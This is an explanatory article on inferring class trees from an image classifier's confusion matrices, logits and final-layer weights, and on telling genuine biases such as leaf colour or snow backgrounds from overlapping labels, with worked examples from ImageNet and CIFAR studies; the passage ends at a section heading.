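# Finding Biases in an Image Classifier from the Tree of Classes It Implies

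## Classifiers, class trees and spurious correlations

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph one label from a fixed list. The list is usually flat, so nothing in the training data marks "tabby cat" and "lynx" as more closely related to each other than to "garbage truck". After training, the classifier still treats some classes as more similar than others. It mistakes a tabby for a lynx more readily than for a truck, and pictures that score high for one cat tend to score fairly high for the other. One can use these similarities to build a class tree, a hierarchy whose leaves are the classes and whose branches group classes the classifier treats as similar.

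Most of such a tree tends to look sensible, with birds near birds and vehicles near vehicles, but occasionally a class is grouped with others that seem unrelated to it. In *From Logits to Hierarchies*, Palumbo, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2024) built a tree from a classifier with a thousand classes and found sleds and snowmobiles merged with Arctic dogs, which they read as a hint of potential bias in the model. The classifier may recognise all of them partly by the snow. But two classes can also become neighbours for harmless reasons, so the question is when an odd grouping reveals a problem with the model.

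### From a photograph to a predicted class

Take a photograph of a tabby cat. The classifier, nowadays nearly always a neural network, turns the pixels into a long series of intermediate numbers and finally into one raw score per class. These raw scores are the logits. They can be positive or negative, so a last step, the softmax function, converts them into probabilities that sum to one. If class $i$ has logit $z_i$, its probability is

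$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where the sum runs over all the classes. Suppose there are only four classes, and the logits come out as 6 for tabby, 5 for tiger cat, 3 for lynx and −1 for garbage truck. Softmax turns these into roughly 0.705, 0.259, 0.035 and 0.0006. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, here tabby. Softmax never changes the order of the scores, so the highest logit always wins.

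A user normally sees only the top answer, "tabby", and not that the classifier also rated lynx about 55 times as likely as garbage truck. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gives a similar example, in which a network may have only a tiny chance of mistaking a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still many times more likely than mistaking it for a carrot. Training rewards a high probability on the correct class, and the ranking of the wrong classes is a side effect.

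The side effect holds a surprising amount of information. Hinton and colleagues trained a large network on handwritten digits, then trained a smaller one to reproduce its probabilities on images that included no 3s. The smaller network could learn about 3s only from the small probabilities of "3" that the large network gave to other digits. It still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. Most of its errors came from a single number in the network that made "3" too unlikely an answer. When the researchers corrected that number, using the test set to choose its value, the network recognised 98.6% of the threes.

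### ImageNet-1K and WordNet

The standard dataset for this kind of work is ImageNet-1K. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), it has 1,281,167 training images, with 732 to 1,300 per class, and 50,000 validation images, 50 per class, which researchers hold back from training and use to measure accuracy. Each image has exactly one label. The thousand classes are an uneven sample of the world, and 120 of them are dog breeds. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024) counts 410 classes of organisms, 522 of artifacts and 68 others.

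The classes come from WordNet, a database of English words arranged by meaning. WordNet groups synonyms into a single entry and links each entry to broader ones, such as bird to vertebrate and vertebrate to organism. Following these links upward from the thousand classes gives a reference taxonomy, a human-made hierarchy of the same classes. Researchers still take broad categories from WordNet. For example, *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) uses it to tag ImageNet pictures with concepts such as plant, tool and vehicle.

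ImageNet's makers labeled its pictures by searching the web for each class name and paying online workers to confirm that the pictures showed that class. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) point out in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* that the workers never chose between classes and did not know what the other classes were. A picture of a desk with a computer on it could therefore enter the dataset as "desk", "monitor" or "computer keyboard", depending on which search had found it.

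### From confusions to a tree

A confusion matrix can show which classes are close to each other. It has a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class, and each cell counts how many images of the row's class the classifier assigned to the column's class. Every count off the diagonal is a mistake. With a thousand classes, most of the million cells are empty, but the mistakes are far from random. Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017), in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, reordered the rows and columns to put similar classes together, and found that more than 98% of the errors fell into two blocks, one for natural objects and one for artifacts. These blocks, and smaller ones inside them, appeared even though the networks had never used the WordNet hierarchy in training.

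Building a tree from closeness requires a distance between every pair of classes and a procedure for merging them. The usual procedure, agglomerative clustering, starts with each class in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until one remains, which takes 999 merges for a thousand classes. It also requires a linkage rule to calculate the distance between groups from the distances between their classes. Single linkage takes the smallest distance between a member of one group and a member of the other, complete linkage takes the largest, and average linkage takes the mean over all such pairs.

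The choice of rule can change which classes end up next to each other. For example, four classes might have these made-up distances: tabby to tiger cat 2, tiger cat to lynx 3, lynx to leopard 3.5, tabby to lynx 5, tiger cat to leopard 6.5, tabby to leopard 8.5. Every rule merges tabby and tiger cat first, at distance 2, but the rules differ on the next merge.

| Linkage | Next merge | Last merge |
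|---|---|---|
| Single | Lynx joins the two domestic cats at 3 | Leopard joins at 3.5 |
| Average | Lynx and leopard merge at 3.5 | The two pairs merge at 5.75 |
| Complete | Lynx and leopard merge at 3.5 | The two pairs merge at 8.5 |

So the linkage rule can group the lynx with either the tabby or the leopard, even though the classifier and the six numbers stay the same. An odd neighbour may be a result of the rule, so it is worth checking whether the grouping persists under a different one before interpreting it.

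A dendrogram is a drawing of such a tree. Its leaves are the classes, each node is a merge, and the height of a node usually shows the distance at which the merge happened. Left-to-right order means very little, because any branch can be flipped about its node without changing the tree. In the average-linkage tree above, tiger cat and lynx may appear side by side even though their branches meet only at the top.

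A safer way to judge how close two classes are is to find their lowest common ancestor, the deepest node with both beneath it. For tabby and tiger cat, this node is at height 2. For tiger cat and lynx, it is the root, at 5.75. "Neighbours" in a class tree are classes whose lowest common ancestor is low in the tree, with few other leaves under it. The same idea works on a tree made by people. The literature review *Hierarchy in Vision Models* (Stevens, 2024) describes a proposal by Bertinetto and colleagues to grade wrong answers by distance in the ImageNet hierarchy, so that calling a cat a dog is a less serious mistake than calling it a jet plane.

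### Spurious correlations

A spurious correlation is a cue that predicts a class in the training data but isn't part of what makes something a member of that class. In the standard example, photographs of cows tend to include grass, so grass predicts "cow", even though an animal doesn't have to be on grass to be a cow.

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran three photographs through a commercial image-tagging service. For cows on a pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels all described the scene, including water, beach and seashore. It labelled a second seaside picture "mammal" but not "cow". In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) attributed the failure to detect the cow to the absence of grass.

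Three photographs are only anecdotal evidence. The main experiment by Beery and colleagues tested a classifier on pictures from automatic wildlife cameras, each fixed in one spot. Its error rate was 19% at locations it had seen in training and 41% at new ones. When the researchers cropped each picture to the animal, removing most of the background, the rates fell to 8% and nearly 20%, so the error still more than doubled at new locations. The background is therefore probably only part of the problem. Lighting and camera type also differ from place to place.

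### Why two classes end up side by side

The simplest reason a classifier confuses two classes is that their objects look alike. French horns and cornets are both coiled brass instruments, and a classifier that mixes them up has at least recognised the kind of object. Such confusions are especially common among living things. Peychev and colleagues counted any label that matched an object in the picture as correct, and found that confusions between very similar classes accounted for up to 88% of classifiers' remaining errors on organisms and up to 50% on artifacts. Classes with unrelated meanings can also share visual features. Alsallakh and colleagues found units in one network that responded to the pose of vehicles and also responded strongly to mammals.

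Two classes may also appear in the same photographs. Tsipras and colleagues had people re-examine 10,000 validation images and found objects from more than one class in 2,156 of them; Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, estimate the share at 15% to 21%. Sea anemones regularly appear with anemone fish, microphones with stages, and pickelhaubes (spiked helmets) with military uniforms. A classifier that splits its probability between "microphone" and "stage" may therefore be describing the picture correctly. The effect is large enough to appear between groups of classes. When Tsipras and colleagues sorted ImageNet into 11 broad categories, the categories that a network confused were largely the ones whose objects appeared in the same pictures.

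A shared setting can also lead a classifier to associate two classes, even if their objects never appear together. Fireboats and fountains, for example, both come with jets of water. Hinton and colleagues grouped the classes that their network often predicted together on a Google dataset with 15,000 labels. One group contained several kinds of bridge and, less obviously, "chimney". Another contained "tea party", "Easter", "bridal shower" and "baby shower", occasions that presumably look similar. In practice, it is hard to distinguish the effect of a shared setting from that of appearing in the same photographs. Dogs and sleds are both found on snow, but they also appear together because dogs pull sleds.

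Finally, labels may overlap, so that more than one correctly describes the same object. ImageNet-1K has classes for both "laptop" and "notebook computer", and for both "African elephant" and "tusker", meaning an animal with tusks. Its makers tried to prevent such overlaps by never choosing a class that was an ancestor of another in WordNet, but some remained. Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, an open model that matches pictures to text, on the training images labelled "laptop". It classified 36% of them as laptops and 45% as notebooks. Alsallakh and colleagues estimate that about 5% of classes have problems of this sort, while Kisel and colleagues list 151 of the thousand, partly because they include classes that merely tend to occur together.

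### When a grouping counts as a bias

Similarity between objects is not a bias. A French horn and a cornet, for example, belong next to each other in the tree. Overlapping labels, such as "laptop" and "notebook computer", are a fault in the list of classes, and better training would not teach a classifier to tell them apart.

Shared photographs and shared settings are the suspicious cases, but they count as a bias only if the classifier's answer depends on the cue instead of the object. The classifier may then miss the object when the cue is absent, as with the cow on the beach, or report the object when only the cue is present. In an example from Peychev and colleagues, a model labelled a picture of a person in a ski mask in front of the Alps "ski", although there were no skis in it.

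Neuhaus and colleagues make a similar distinction. A bird feeder is a *correlated* feature of the class "hummingbird", because it often appears in pictures of hummingbirds but does not guarantee one. It becomes a *spurious* feature once the classifier uses it as evidence, and a *harmful* one if the classifier answers "hummingbird" when shown a feeder with no bird. They found four ImageNet classifiers that made this mistake. The spurious category is the debatable one, because people use context too, and a classifier that grows slightly more confident about a hummingbird near a feeder is arguably doing nothing wrong.

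The tree doesn't show why two classes merge. Laptops and notebooks can merge at the same height as two classes that share only a background. Finding the reason requires looking at the images, and even then the causes are hard to separate. Peychev and colleagues compared their automatic sorting of one model's errors with human experts' judgments. Of the 52 errors that the experts attributed to spurious correlations, the automatic method attributed 7 to the same cause, put 22 down to confusion between similar things, and left 23 unexplained. It classed the 22 as confusion partly because it always assigns the mildest explanation that fits.

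## Trees built from a classifier's mistakes

A classifier's mistakes are the most direct evidence of which classes it treats as similar. Anyone with labelled test images can collect these mistakes and build a class tree from them, even without access to the classifier's weights or logits.

The procedure starts from the confusion matrix. Dividing each row by its total gives error rates, so that a class with many test images doesn't look more confusable merely because of its size. If $M_{ij}$ is the number of images of class $i$ that the classifier labelled $j$, the error rate from $i$ to $j$ is

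$$R_{ij} = \frac{M_{ij}}{\sum_k M_{ik}}$$

The rate from $i$ to $j$ usually differs from the rate from $j$ to $i$, but clustering needs a single number per pair. The next step therefore averages the two directions and subtracts the result from one, which makes frequent confusion a short distance:

$$d_{ij} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(R_{ij} + R_{ji}\right)$$

Agglomerative clustering, often with average linkage, then builds the tree.

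*Deep Multimodal Wearable Sensor Fusion for Detection of Body-Focused Repetitive Behaviors* (2026) applies this method to wrist-sensor recordings of eight gestures, such as pulling hair and pinching skin. The two lowest merges joined eyebrow-pulling with eyelash-pulling and neck-pinching with neck-scratching. Both were at a distance of about 0.80, which means an average error rate of 20% between the gestures in each pair. The tree grouped gestures more by body part than by type of movement. For example, neck-pinching merged with neck-scratching before it merged with cheek-pinching.

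### A confusion that disappears from the tree

Suppose a classifier has only four classes: man, woman, flatfish and ray (a flat-bodied relative of sharks). The error rates below are invented.

| Pair | Error rates | Average | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man and woman | Man to woman 0.12, woman to man 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| Flatfish and ray | Flatfish to ray 0.09, ray to flatfish 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
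| Flatfish and man | Flatfish to man 0.10, man to flatfish 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Each of the other three pairs | 0 in both directions | 0 | 1 |

Man and woman merge first, at a height of 0.87, and flatfish and ray merge next, at 0.90. Average linkage then joins the two pairs at (0.94 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.985. If the classifier had never confused flatfish with men, this last merge would have happened at 1. The confusion lowers the top node by only 0.015, and the tree doesn't show which two classes caused the difference.

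Yet this classifier calls a flatfish a man slightly more often than it calls it a ray. Averaging the rates in the two directions hides this, because the classifier rarely calls a man a flatfish. Taking the larger of the two rates instead gives 0.10 for flatfish and man and 0.11 for flatfish and ray, so the tree keeps its shape. The tree also hides the mistake because each class has only one place in it, and the flatfish's is beside the ray. A graph can represent each class as a point and each kind of mistake as a weighted arrow, so it keeps the arrow from flatfish to man.

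### Looking for errors outside the blocks

The *Blocks* system, which Alsallakh and colleagues built in 2017, shows the confusion matrix alongside a hierarchy of the classes. For ImageNet, this hierarchy is WordNet. For a dataset without a reference taxonomy, the user can build one by running a reordering algorithm on the whole matrix and then on each block that appears. Errors outside the blocks, which would include the classifier's mistaking flatfish for men, are confusions between classes that seem unrelated. The researchers considered these "block outliers" especially worth exploring.

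When the researchers kept only the cells with at least ten errors, a fifth of a class's 50 validation images, many of the remaining outliers pointed to faults in the list of classes. ImageNet-1K has "missile" twice, under different branches of WordNet. It has both "mushroom" and "bolete", a kind of mushroom, and both "airplane" and "wing". "Bookstore" and "library" have similar meanings, and the classifier often confused "groom" with "suit", since a groom usually wears one. The researchers also found wrong labels, including a lion labelled as a monkey, by searching for errors in which the classifier was very confident of its answer and gave the official label almost no probability.

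The researchers also found problems with the model by altering the images and looking at how the errors changed. When they removed colour, the precision of GoogLeNet, a network from 2014, fell by 60% for fruits and 67% for dishes, while electronic equipment was unaffected. The network now confused food with tableware, fungi and fishes, among other things. Precision fell by 84% for lifeboats and 58% for tennis balls. The training pictures of both showed objects of a particular colour, and the network had learned to depend on that colour even though the objects have distinctive shapes. Rotating the images by 90 degrees reduced precision by 55% for vehicles and 50% for buildings. These experiments are better evidence of what the network relies on than the original errors, because the researchers changed one property of the image and left the object in place.

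### Kang and Lin's algorithm

Kang and Lin (2021), in *Computing Class Hierarchies from Classifiers*, automated the construction of the tree. They used the same averaged error rates, which they treated as similarities $S_{ij}$, but allowed more than two classes to merge at once. Classes $i$ and $j$ qualify for a merge if $S_{ij}$ is above zero and

$$S_{ij} + r\,m \;\ge\; \max\left(\{S_{ik} : k \ne i\} \cup \{S_{jk} : k \ne j\}\right)$$

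where $m$ is the largest similarity between any two classes and $r$ is a tolerance that the user sets. In other words, neither class may have another partner that is clearly closer. Three classes merge together only if every pair among them qualifies. The algorithm then averages the similarities between the new groups and repeats the process. A larger $r$ produces a flatter tree, and Kang and Lin mostly used 0.05 or 0.1.

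The algorithm can also put a class in two places. A cat resembles both a dog and a tiger, so "cat" may appear once with each. With the invented rates, this does not solve the flatfish problem at the usual settings. The similarity between flatfish and man is 0.06, and a tolerance of 0.1 raises it only to 0.073, well below the 0.13 between man and woman. The pair would qualify only at a tolerance of about 0.54, and at that level the algorithm would also merge many other classes on weak evidence.

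Kang and Lin tested the algorithm on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. They used two networks, with accuracies of 93.64% and 97.61%, and got nearly identical trees. The main difference was that the weaker network's tree merged frogs with birds. Both trees arranged the other eight classes as WordNet does. Kang and Lin took this as a sign that the method is robust, which seems fair, although ten classes such as "ship" and "horse" are an easy test.

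They also compared their result with an older approach that measures the distance between two classes by comparing their entire rows in the confusion matrix. They found the resulting tree hard to justify. The likely reason is that the largest number in each row is the count of correct answers, so two classes can look close just because the classifier recognises both poorly.

The method works on any classifier, not only image classifiers. For one that guesses a speaker's native language from recorded English, the tree grouped Hindi with Telugu and put Chinese, Japanese and Korean together on a separate branch. Hindi and Telugu belong to different language families, so the tree is not a family tree of languages. The classifier is presumably responding to features of Indian English. When Kang and Lin allowed a class to appear twice, Turkish appeared a second time, beside Arabic.

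### GRAPHIC: confusions as a directed graph

Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues (2026), in *The Confusion is Real*, use a graph instead of a tree and keep the two directions of error separate. Their method, GRAPHIC, also looks inside the network. A neural network processes an image in a series of layers, and an ordinary confusion matrix reflects only the answer that comes out of the last one. To get a matrix for a hidden layer $k$, the researchers take the numbers $h^{(k)}$ that the layer produces and train a linear classifier on them:

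$$z^{(k)} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W^{(k)} h^{(k)} + b^{(k)}\right)$$

Here $W^{(k)}$ and $b^{(k)}$ are the linear classifier's own weights, and the network does not change. Training the linear classifier on the true labels measures how well a simple rule could separate the classes at that depth. Training it on the network's predictions instead shows how far the network's eventual answers, including the wrong ones, are already present in the layer. The researchers preferred the predictions when studying what the network had learned. They trained on 80% of the training images and computed confusion matrices from the remaining 20% and from the validation set.

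They then set the diagonal of each matrix to zero and treated every other cell $C_{ij}$ as the weight of an arrow from class $i$ to class $j$. To find communities, meaning groups of classes with many confusions among themselves, they used a quantity from network science called modularity:

$$Q = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i,j\ \text{in the same group}}\left(C_{ij} - \frac{\mathrm{out}_i\,\mathrm{in}_j}{t}\right)$$

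In this formula, $t$ is the total weight of all arrows, $\mathrm{out}_i$ is the weight leaving class $i$, and $\mathrm{in}_j$ is the weight arriving at class $j$. The subtracted term is the weight expected between the two classes if the arrows ended at random. An algorithm searches for the grouping with the highest $Q$, and this search also determines the number of groups. By convention, values of $Q$ above 0.3 indicate meaningful structure.

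In the invented example, the total weight is 0.58, and 0.46 of it, or 79%, stays within the pairs man–woman and flatfish–ray. With random arrows, 50% would stay there, so $Q$ is about 0.30. Moving the flatfish to the group with the man and the woman lowers $Q$ to −0.06. Dividing the classes into communities would therefore separate the flatfish from the man, as the tree does. The link between them is visible only in the arrow, so it is important to look at the arrows as well as the groups.

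A related quantity, assortativity, measures how well the confusions fit a grouping that people have chosen in advance. The first step is to average the confusion from the classes of group $u$ to those of group $v$, so that large groups don't dominate:

$$E_{uv} = \frac{1}{|G_u|\,|G_v|}\sum_{i \in G_u}\sum_{j \in G_v} C_{ij}$$

After rescaling $E$ so that its entries sum to one, the assortativity is

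$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(E) - \mathbf{1}^{T}EE\mathbf{1}}{1 - \mathbf{1}^{T}EE\mathbf{1}}$$

The trace $\mathrm{Tr}(E)$ is the share of confusion that stays inside groups, and $\mathbf{1}^{T}EE\mathbf{1}$ is the share expected to stay there by chance. The coefficient $r$ equals 1 if every error stays within its group and 0 if the grouping does no better than chance. (This $r$ is unrelated to Kang and Lin's tolerance.) For the groups "people" and "fish" in the example, $r$ is (0.793 − 0.496) / (1 − 0.496), or 0.59. Fröhlich and colleagues count values above 0.7 as high.

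Their main experiments used CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes, and two networks: ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and a small vision transformer. In ResNet-50, the division into natural and man-made things already had fairly high assortativity after one pass through the training data, and this rose with further training. This agrees with Alsallakh and colleagues, who saw the two large blocks of ImageNet errors after the first pass. The 20 official superclasses of CIFAR-100 matched the confusions much less closely, partly because they spread the mammals over several groups. Random groups of the same sizes scored close to zero, so the high value for natural and man-made things isn't just due to using only two groups.

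### Flatfish, maples and children

The real flatfish in CIFAR-100 show much the same pattern as the invented ones. In the second of ResNet-50's four main layers, Fröhlich and colleagues found a strong arrow from flatfish to man and no comparable arrow from man to flatfish, and flatfish sometimes fell into the same community as the human classes. They attribute this to the many flatfish photographs that show anglers holding up their catch. In the final layer, the arrow is barely visible and flatfish is no longer in the human community. Other researchers had already noticed the problem using different methods, which is some evidence that GRAPHIC detects real faults.

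The explanation is convincing, though it comes from looking at the pictures, not from an experiment such as cropping out the anglers. It also suggests a fault in the dataset more than a bias in the network. If the network had learned to treat a man as evidence of a flatfish, it would probably label some ordinary pictures of men "flatfish", but the graph does not show this. For a photograph of a man holding a fish, "man" is a correct description even though it differs from the official label.

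The trees are a better candidate for a spurious correlation. ResNet-50 often took maples for oaks, and somewhat less often oaks for maples. Many of the maples in the dataset have red or yellow autumn leaves, while most of the oaks are green, so the researchers suspected that the network was using leaf colour. They recoloured ten pictures by hand to test this:

- **Autumn maples turned green (3 pictures):** The network changed its answer from maple to oak for two of them and to willow for the third.
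- **Green maples given autumn colours (2 pictures):** One had been wrongly labelled an oak and was now correctly labelled a maple. For the other, already correct, the probability of "maple" rose from 14.62% to 15.67%.
- **Oaks given autumn colours (5 pictures):** Two became maples. The other three remained oaks, but with a higher probability of "maple".

Ten pictures is a small sample, and a rise of one percentage point means little by itself. Still, every change was in the direction the researchers had predicted, and six of the ten answers changed. A class tree would not have raised suspicion, because a maple next to an oak looks sensible. The bias became visible because the confusion was unusually strong and ran more in one direction than the other.

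Man, woman, boy, girl and baby also formed a tight community. Here the researchers blamed the labels. Some pictures show an adult holding a baby, many are too small and blurred to tell a boy from a girl, and no clear age separates a girl from a woman. To check, they had 31 people label the validation pictures of these five classes, with some pictures appearing twice. The participants made fewer errors than the network but confused mostly the same classes, and they gave a repeated picture the same label only 83% of the time. For one picture of a boy, 71% of participants changed their answer.

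The ambiguity of the labels doesn't fully explain the network's mistakes, however. The network mistook women for girls and girls for women, whereas people often mistook girls for women but much less often mistook women for girls. Fröhlich and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the network may have learned to recognise women by their bikinis, which many of the pictures show, and may therefore take a fully clothed woman for a girl.

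On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the transformer's graph mostly revealed overlapping labels. The transformer often classified convertibles as sports cars, and many of the dataset's sports cars are convertibles. It also confused tabby cats with Egyptian cats, but neither with Persian cats. "Tabby" describes a fur pattern, not a breed, and many of the dataset's Egyptian cats have that pattern.

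### Too few errors for too many pairs

Counting errors works less well as the number of classes grows. On the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, Kang and Lin's weaker network made about 636 errors. Ten classes form 45 pairs, so there were about 14 errors per pair. The thousand classes of ImageNet-1K form 499,500 pairs. A classifier with 90% accuracy makes about 5,000 errors on the 50,000 validation images, or one for every hundred pairs. Even if each error fell on a different pair, 494,500 pairs would have none, and the formula would give all of them a distance of exactly 1, so a sled could be as far from an Arctic dog as from a teapot.

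Distances below 1 are often unreliable. With 50 images per class, one error is a rate of 2%. If there are no errors in the other direction, the average rate is 1% and the distance is 0.99. If the classifier truly mistakes 2% of sleds for a certain dog, the chance that none of 50 sled pictures shows this is $0.98^{50}$, or 36%. One photograph may therefore determine whether the two classes are linked at all. This problem affects the rarer, stranger confusions that might reveal a bias, but not very common ones, such as those between near-identical labels.

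Stretcu, Platanios and colleagues (2021), in *Coarse-to-Fine Curriculum Learning*, describe how zeros can split up a natural group. Suppose that a classifier confuses willows only with palms, and oaks only with pines. Each pair merges early, but no errors connect the two pairs, so they meet only at the root, even though all four classes are kinds of tree. Similarly, Kang and Lin's algorithm always attaches a class directly to the root if the classifier never confuses it with another. A more accurate classifier can therefore produce a less informative tree. Fröhlich and colleagues had this problem with their transformer. By the end of training, it was almost 100% accurate on its training images, which left so few arrows in the graph that they could barely interpret it.

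A classifier can also mistake many classes for the same one. According to Stretcu and colleagues, this may happen when one class has far more training images than the others, since guessing the common class is often the mistake that training penalizes least. Every other class then looks closest to that one. Dividing the rows by their totals doesn't help, because it corrects for how many images each class has, not for how often the classifier gives each answer. Fröhlich and colleagues saw something similar in networks early in training. After one pass through the data, ResNet-50 answered "computer keyboard", "sea" and "possum" far too often. When the researchers changed the order of the training images, "road" and "bear" replaced "sea" and "possum".

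### Using probabilities and hidden layers

One remedy is to use the classifier's probabilities instead of only its final answers. The tabby that received a probability of 0.705 for "tabby" and 0.259 for "tiger cat" adds nothing to an ordinary count of errors, because the classifier labelled it correctly. *C2F-CHART* (2024), a paper on classifying charts, adds up the probabilities, so this picture would contribute 0.259 to the cell from tabby to tiger cat. The method then normalises the rows, adds the two directions together and clusters the classes as before. Each image now contributes to every cell in the row for its true class, so almost no cells are exactly zero.

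*Confusion Graph* (Jin, Dou and colleagues, 2017) had already used a version of this idea, with only the five highest scores for each image. In its example, which shows only three scores, a picture of a cat gets 0.5 for "cat", 0.2 for "dog" and 0.1 for "deer". The method rescales these to sum to one, giving 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125, then adds 0.25 to the link between cat and dog and 0.125 to the link between cat and deer. *Visual Confusion Label Tree for Image Classification* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2019) turned such graphs into trees by grouping classes into communities, then grouping those communities, until only one was left. For CIFAR-10, this gave five communities, then two, then the root.

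In the communities for CIFAR-100, flatfish joined otters, whales, turtles and other animals that live in or near water, which Jin and colleagues attributed to similar backgrounds. The link between flatfish and men was missing. Fröhlich and colleagues point out that the method ignores direction and that Jin and colleagues had deleted the weaker links, 95% of them in this case, before looking for communities. Probabilities provide more data, but a later step can still average out or delete a link.

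A classifier's probabilities also don't help much when it is nearly certain of everything. If the correct class gets a probability of 0.999, the other 999 classes of ImageNet-1K share the remaining 0.001, and a few images the classifier is unsure about outweigh hundreds it is confident about. L2H, the algorithm of Palumbo and colleagues, avoids this with a masked softmax, which leaves out the highest-scoring class before computing the probabilities.

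Hidden layers offer another way to get more errors, because a linear classifier on an early layer makes more mistakes than the finished network. The flatfish became easy to see this way. But a confusion in the second layer shows only that the classes are hard to separate there, and later layers may resolve it. It can reveal a fault in the pictures without showing that the network's answers depend on that fault. The method also takes time. Training the linear classifiers for a single layer of ResNet-50, at fifteen stages of the network's training, took about 1.5 to 4 hours on the graphics cards the researchers tried, even when they stopped the classifiers' training early.

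Stretcu and colleagues measured the distance between classes by comparing their weights in the network's final layer, rather than by counting mistakes. This gives a distance for every pair of classes, including those that the classifier never confuses.

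## Trees built from the weights of the final layer

The final layer of a typical classifier does only simple arithmetic. Its input is a list of numbers from the layer before, called the feature vector $h$. The final layer stores one row of weights $w_i$ for each class, usually with a constant $b_i$, and computes the class's logit as

$$z_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i$$

The dot product multiplies each feature by the matching weight and adds the results. It is large when the image strongly shows the features that have large weights in the row, so the row serves as a template for the class. If two rows point in similar directions, the same images tend to score high for both classes.

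The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two rows:

$$\cos(w_i, w_j) = \frac{w_i \cdot w_j}{\lVert w_i \rVert \, \lVert w_j \rVert}$$

The cosine of the angle between two rows of weights is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so it depends only on the rows' directions. It is 1 for rows that point the same way and 0 for rows at right angles. One minus the cosine serves as the distance between two rows, and agglomerative clustering builds a tree from these distances.

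Suppose a network has three features, which respond to fur, sled runners and snow. The row for "husky" is (1, 0, 2), the row for "sled" is (0, 1, 2) and the row for "poodle" is (1, 0, 0). The cosine is 0.8 for husky and sled but 0.45 for husky and poodle, so the husky merges with the sled first. Real networks have hundreds or thousands of features, and few have a clear meaning, so the reason for a merge is much harder to find.

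The method needs no images. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) computed the distances between all thousand ImageNet classes for ten networks and averaged them in under two minutes, without a graphics card.

Adding the same vector to every row changes all of an image's logits by the same amount, so the softmax probabilities stay the same, but the cosines between rows can change a lot. For example, the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0, but after adding (10, 10) to both, the cosine is 0.995. Subtracting the average row from every row before computing the cosines removes this ambiguity.

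### Neural-Backed Decision Trees

*NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020) used these trees to make predictions. Its Neural-Backed Decision Tree keeps a network's earlier layers and replaces the final layer's single choice among all classes with a series of choices between branches.

They first cluster the length-normalised rows to get the tree. Each leaf keeps its class's row as its vector, and each higher node gets the average of the rows beneath it. For a new image, the method takes the dot product of the features with the vector of each child of a node, and a softmax turns these scores into a probability for each branch. The probability of class $k$ is the product of the branch probabilities on the way down to it:

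$$p(k) = \prod_{i \in P_k} p\big(C_k(i) \mid i\big)$$

Here $P_k$ is the path from the root to class $k$, and $C_k(i)$ is the next node on that path after node $i$. Because the dot product with an average equals the average of the dot products, a node's score is the mean of the logits of the classes beneath it.

Using the tree can change the predicted class. Suppose a picture gets logits of 4 for husky, 0 for poodle, 3 for sled and 3 for snowmobile. An ordinary softmax gives husky the highest probability, 0.57. If the tree first separates dogs from snow vehicles, the poodle's low logit pulls the dogs' mean down to 2, while the vehicles' mean is 3, so the vehicle branch gets a probability of 0.73. The final probabilities are 0.37 for sled, 0.37 for snowmobile and 0.26 for husky.

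Such losses are common in practice. When Wan and colleagues ran the tree on an ordinarily trained ResNet18, a small standard network, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 75.92% to 61.93%. On Tiny ImageNet it fell from 64.13% to 45.51%. They therefore kept the tree but trained the network again from scratch, rewarding correct answers from the tree as well as from the ordinary final layer. For an image of class $k$, the penalty to minimise was

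$$\mathcal{L} = -\beta_t \log q_k - \omega_t \log p(k)$$

where $q_k$ is the ordinary softmax probability and $p(k)$ is the tree's. The weight $\omega_t$ starts at zero and grows during training, because the rows mean little at first, while $\beta_t$ shrinks. After this training, the tree reached 77.09% on CIFAR-100, slightly better than the original network. On ImageNet, with a network called EfficientNet, it reached 76.60%, against 77.23% for the original.

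Retraining produces a new model whose earlier layers have adapted to the tree. Looking for biases in an existing classifier requires a tree that describes the model without changing it. The good accuracy of a Neural-Backed Decision Tree is therefore not evidence that the tree described the original network well. The 14-point loss without retraining doesn't show that the description was wrong either, since a tree can correctly record which rows are close and still be a poor way to choose between classes.

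Researchers also use weight-based trees to guide training rather than to make predictions. *HCL-FF* (Yao, Chen and Kuo, 2026) clusters the rows of a linear classifier's weight matrix and uses the resulting groups as broad labels for the early layers of a network.

### Clustered weights against WordNet

Wan and colleagues compared several trees on ResNet18. Two were decision trees grown on the network's feature vectors for the training data. One was an ordinary tree, and the other, OC1, can combine several features in a single split.

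| Tree | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 94.97% | 75.92% | 64.13% |
| Clustered weights | 94.82% | 77.09% | 64.23% |
| WordNet | 94.37% | 74.08% | 60.26% |
| Ordinary decision tree | 93.97% | 64.45% | 52.09% |
| OC1 | 94.33% | 38.67% | 15.63% |

The researchers blamed overfitting for the poor results of the two data-based trees. They faulted WordNet for arranging classes by concept, while a network sorts them by appearance. WordNet places birds closer to cats than to planes because birds and cats are both animals, but in photographs birds and planes are both often in the sky.

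But grouping birds with planes might also point to a bias. A tree scores higher in this comparison when it fits the cues the network uses, whether or not those cues are sound, so the weight-based tree's higher accuracy doesn't mean its groups are more correct than WordNet's.

### Nodes that WordNet cannot name

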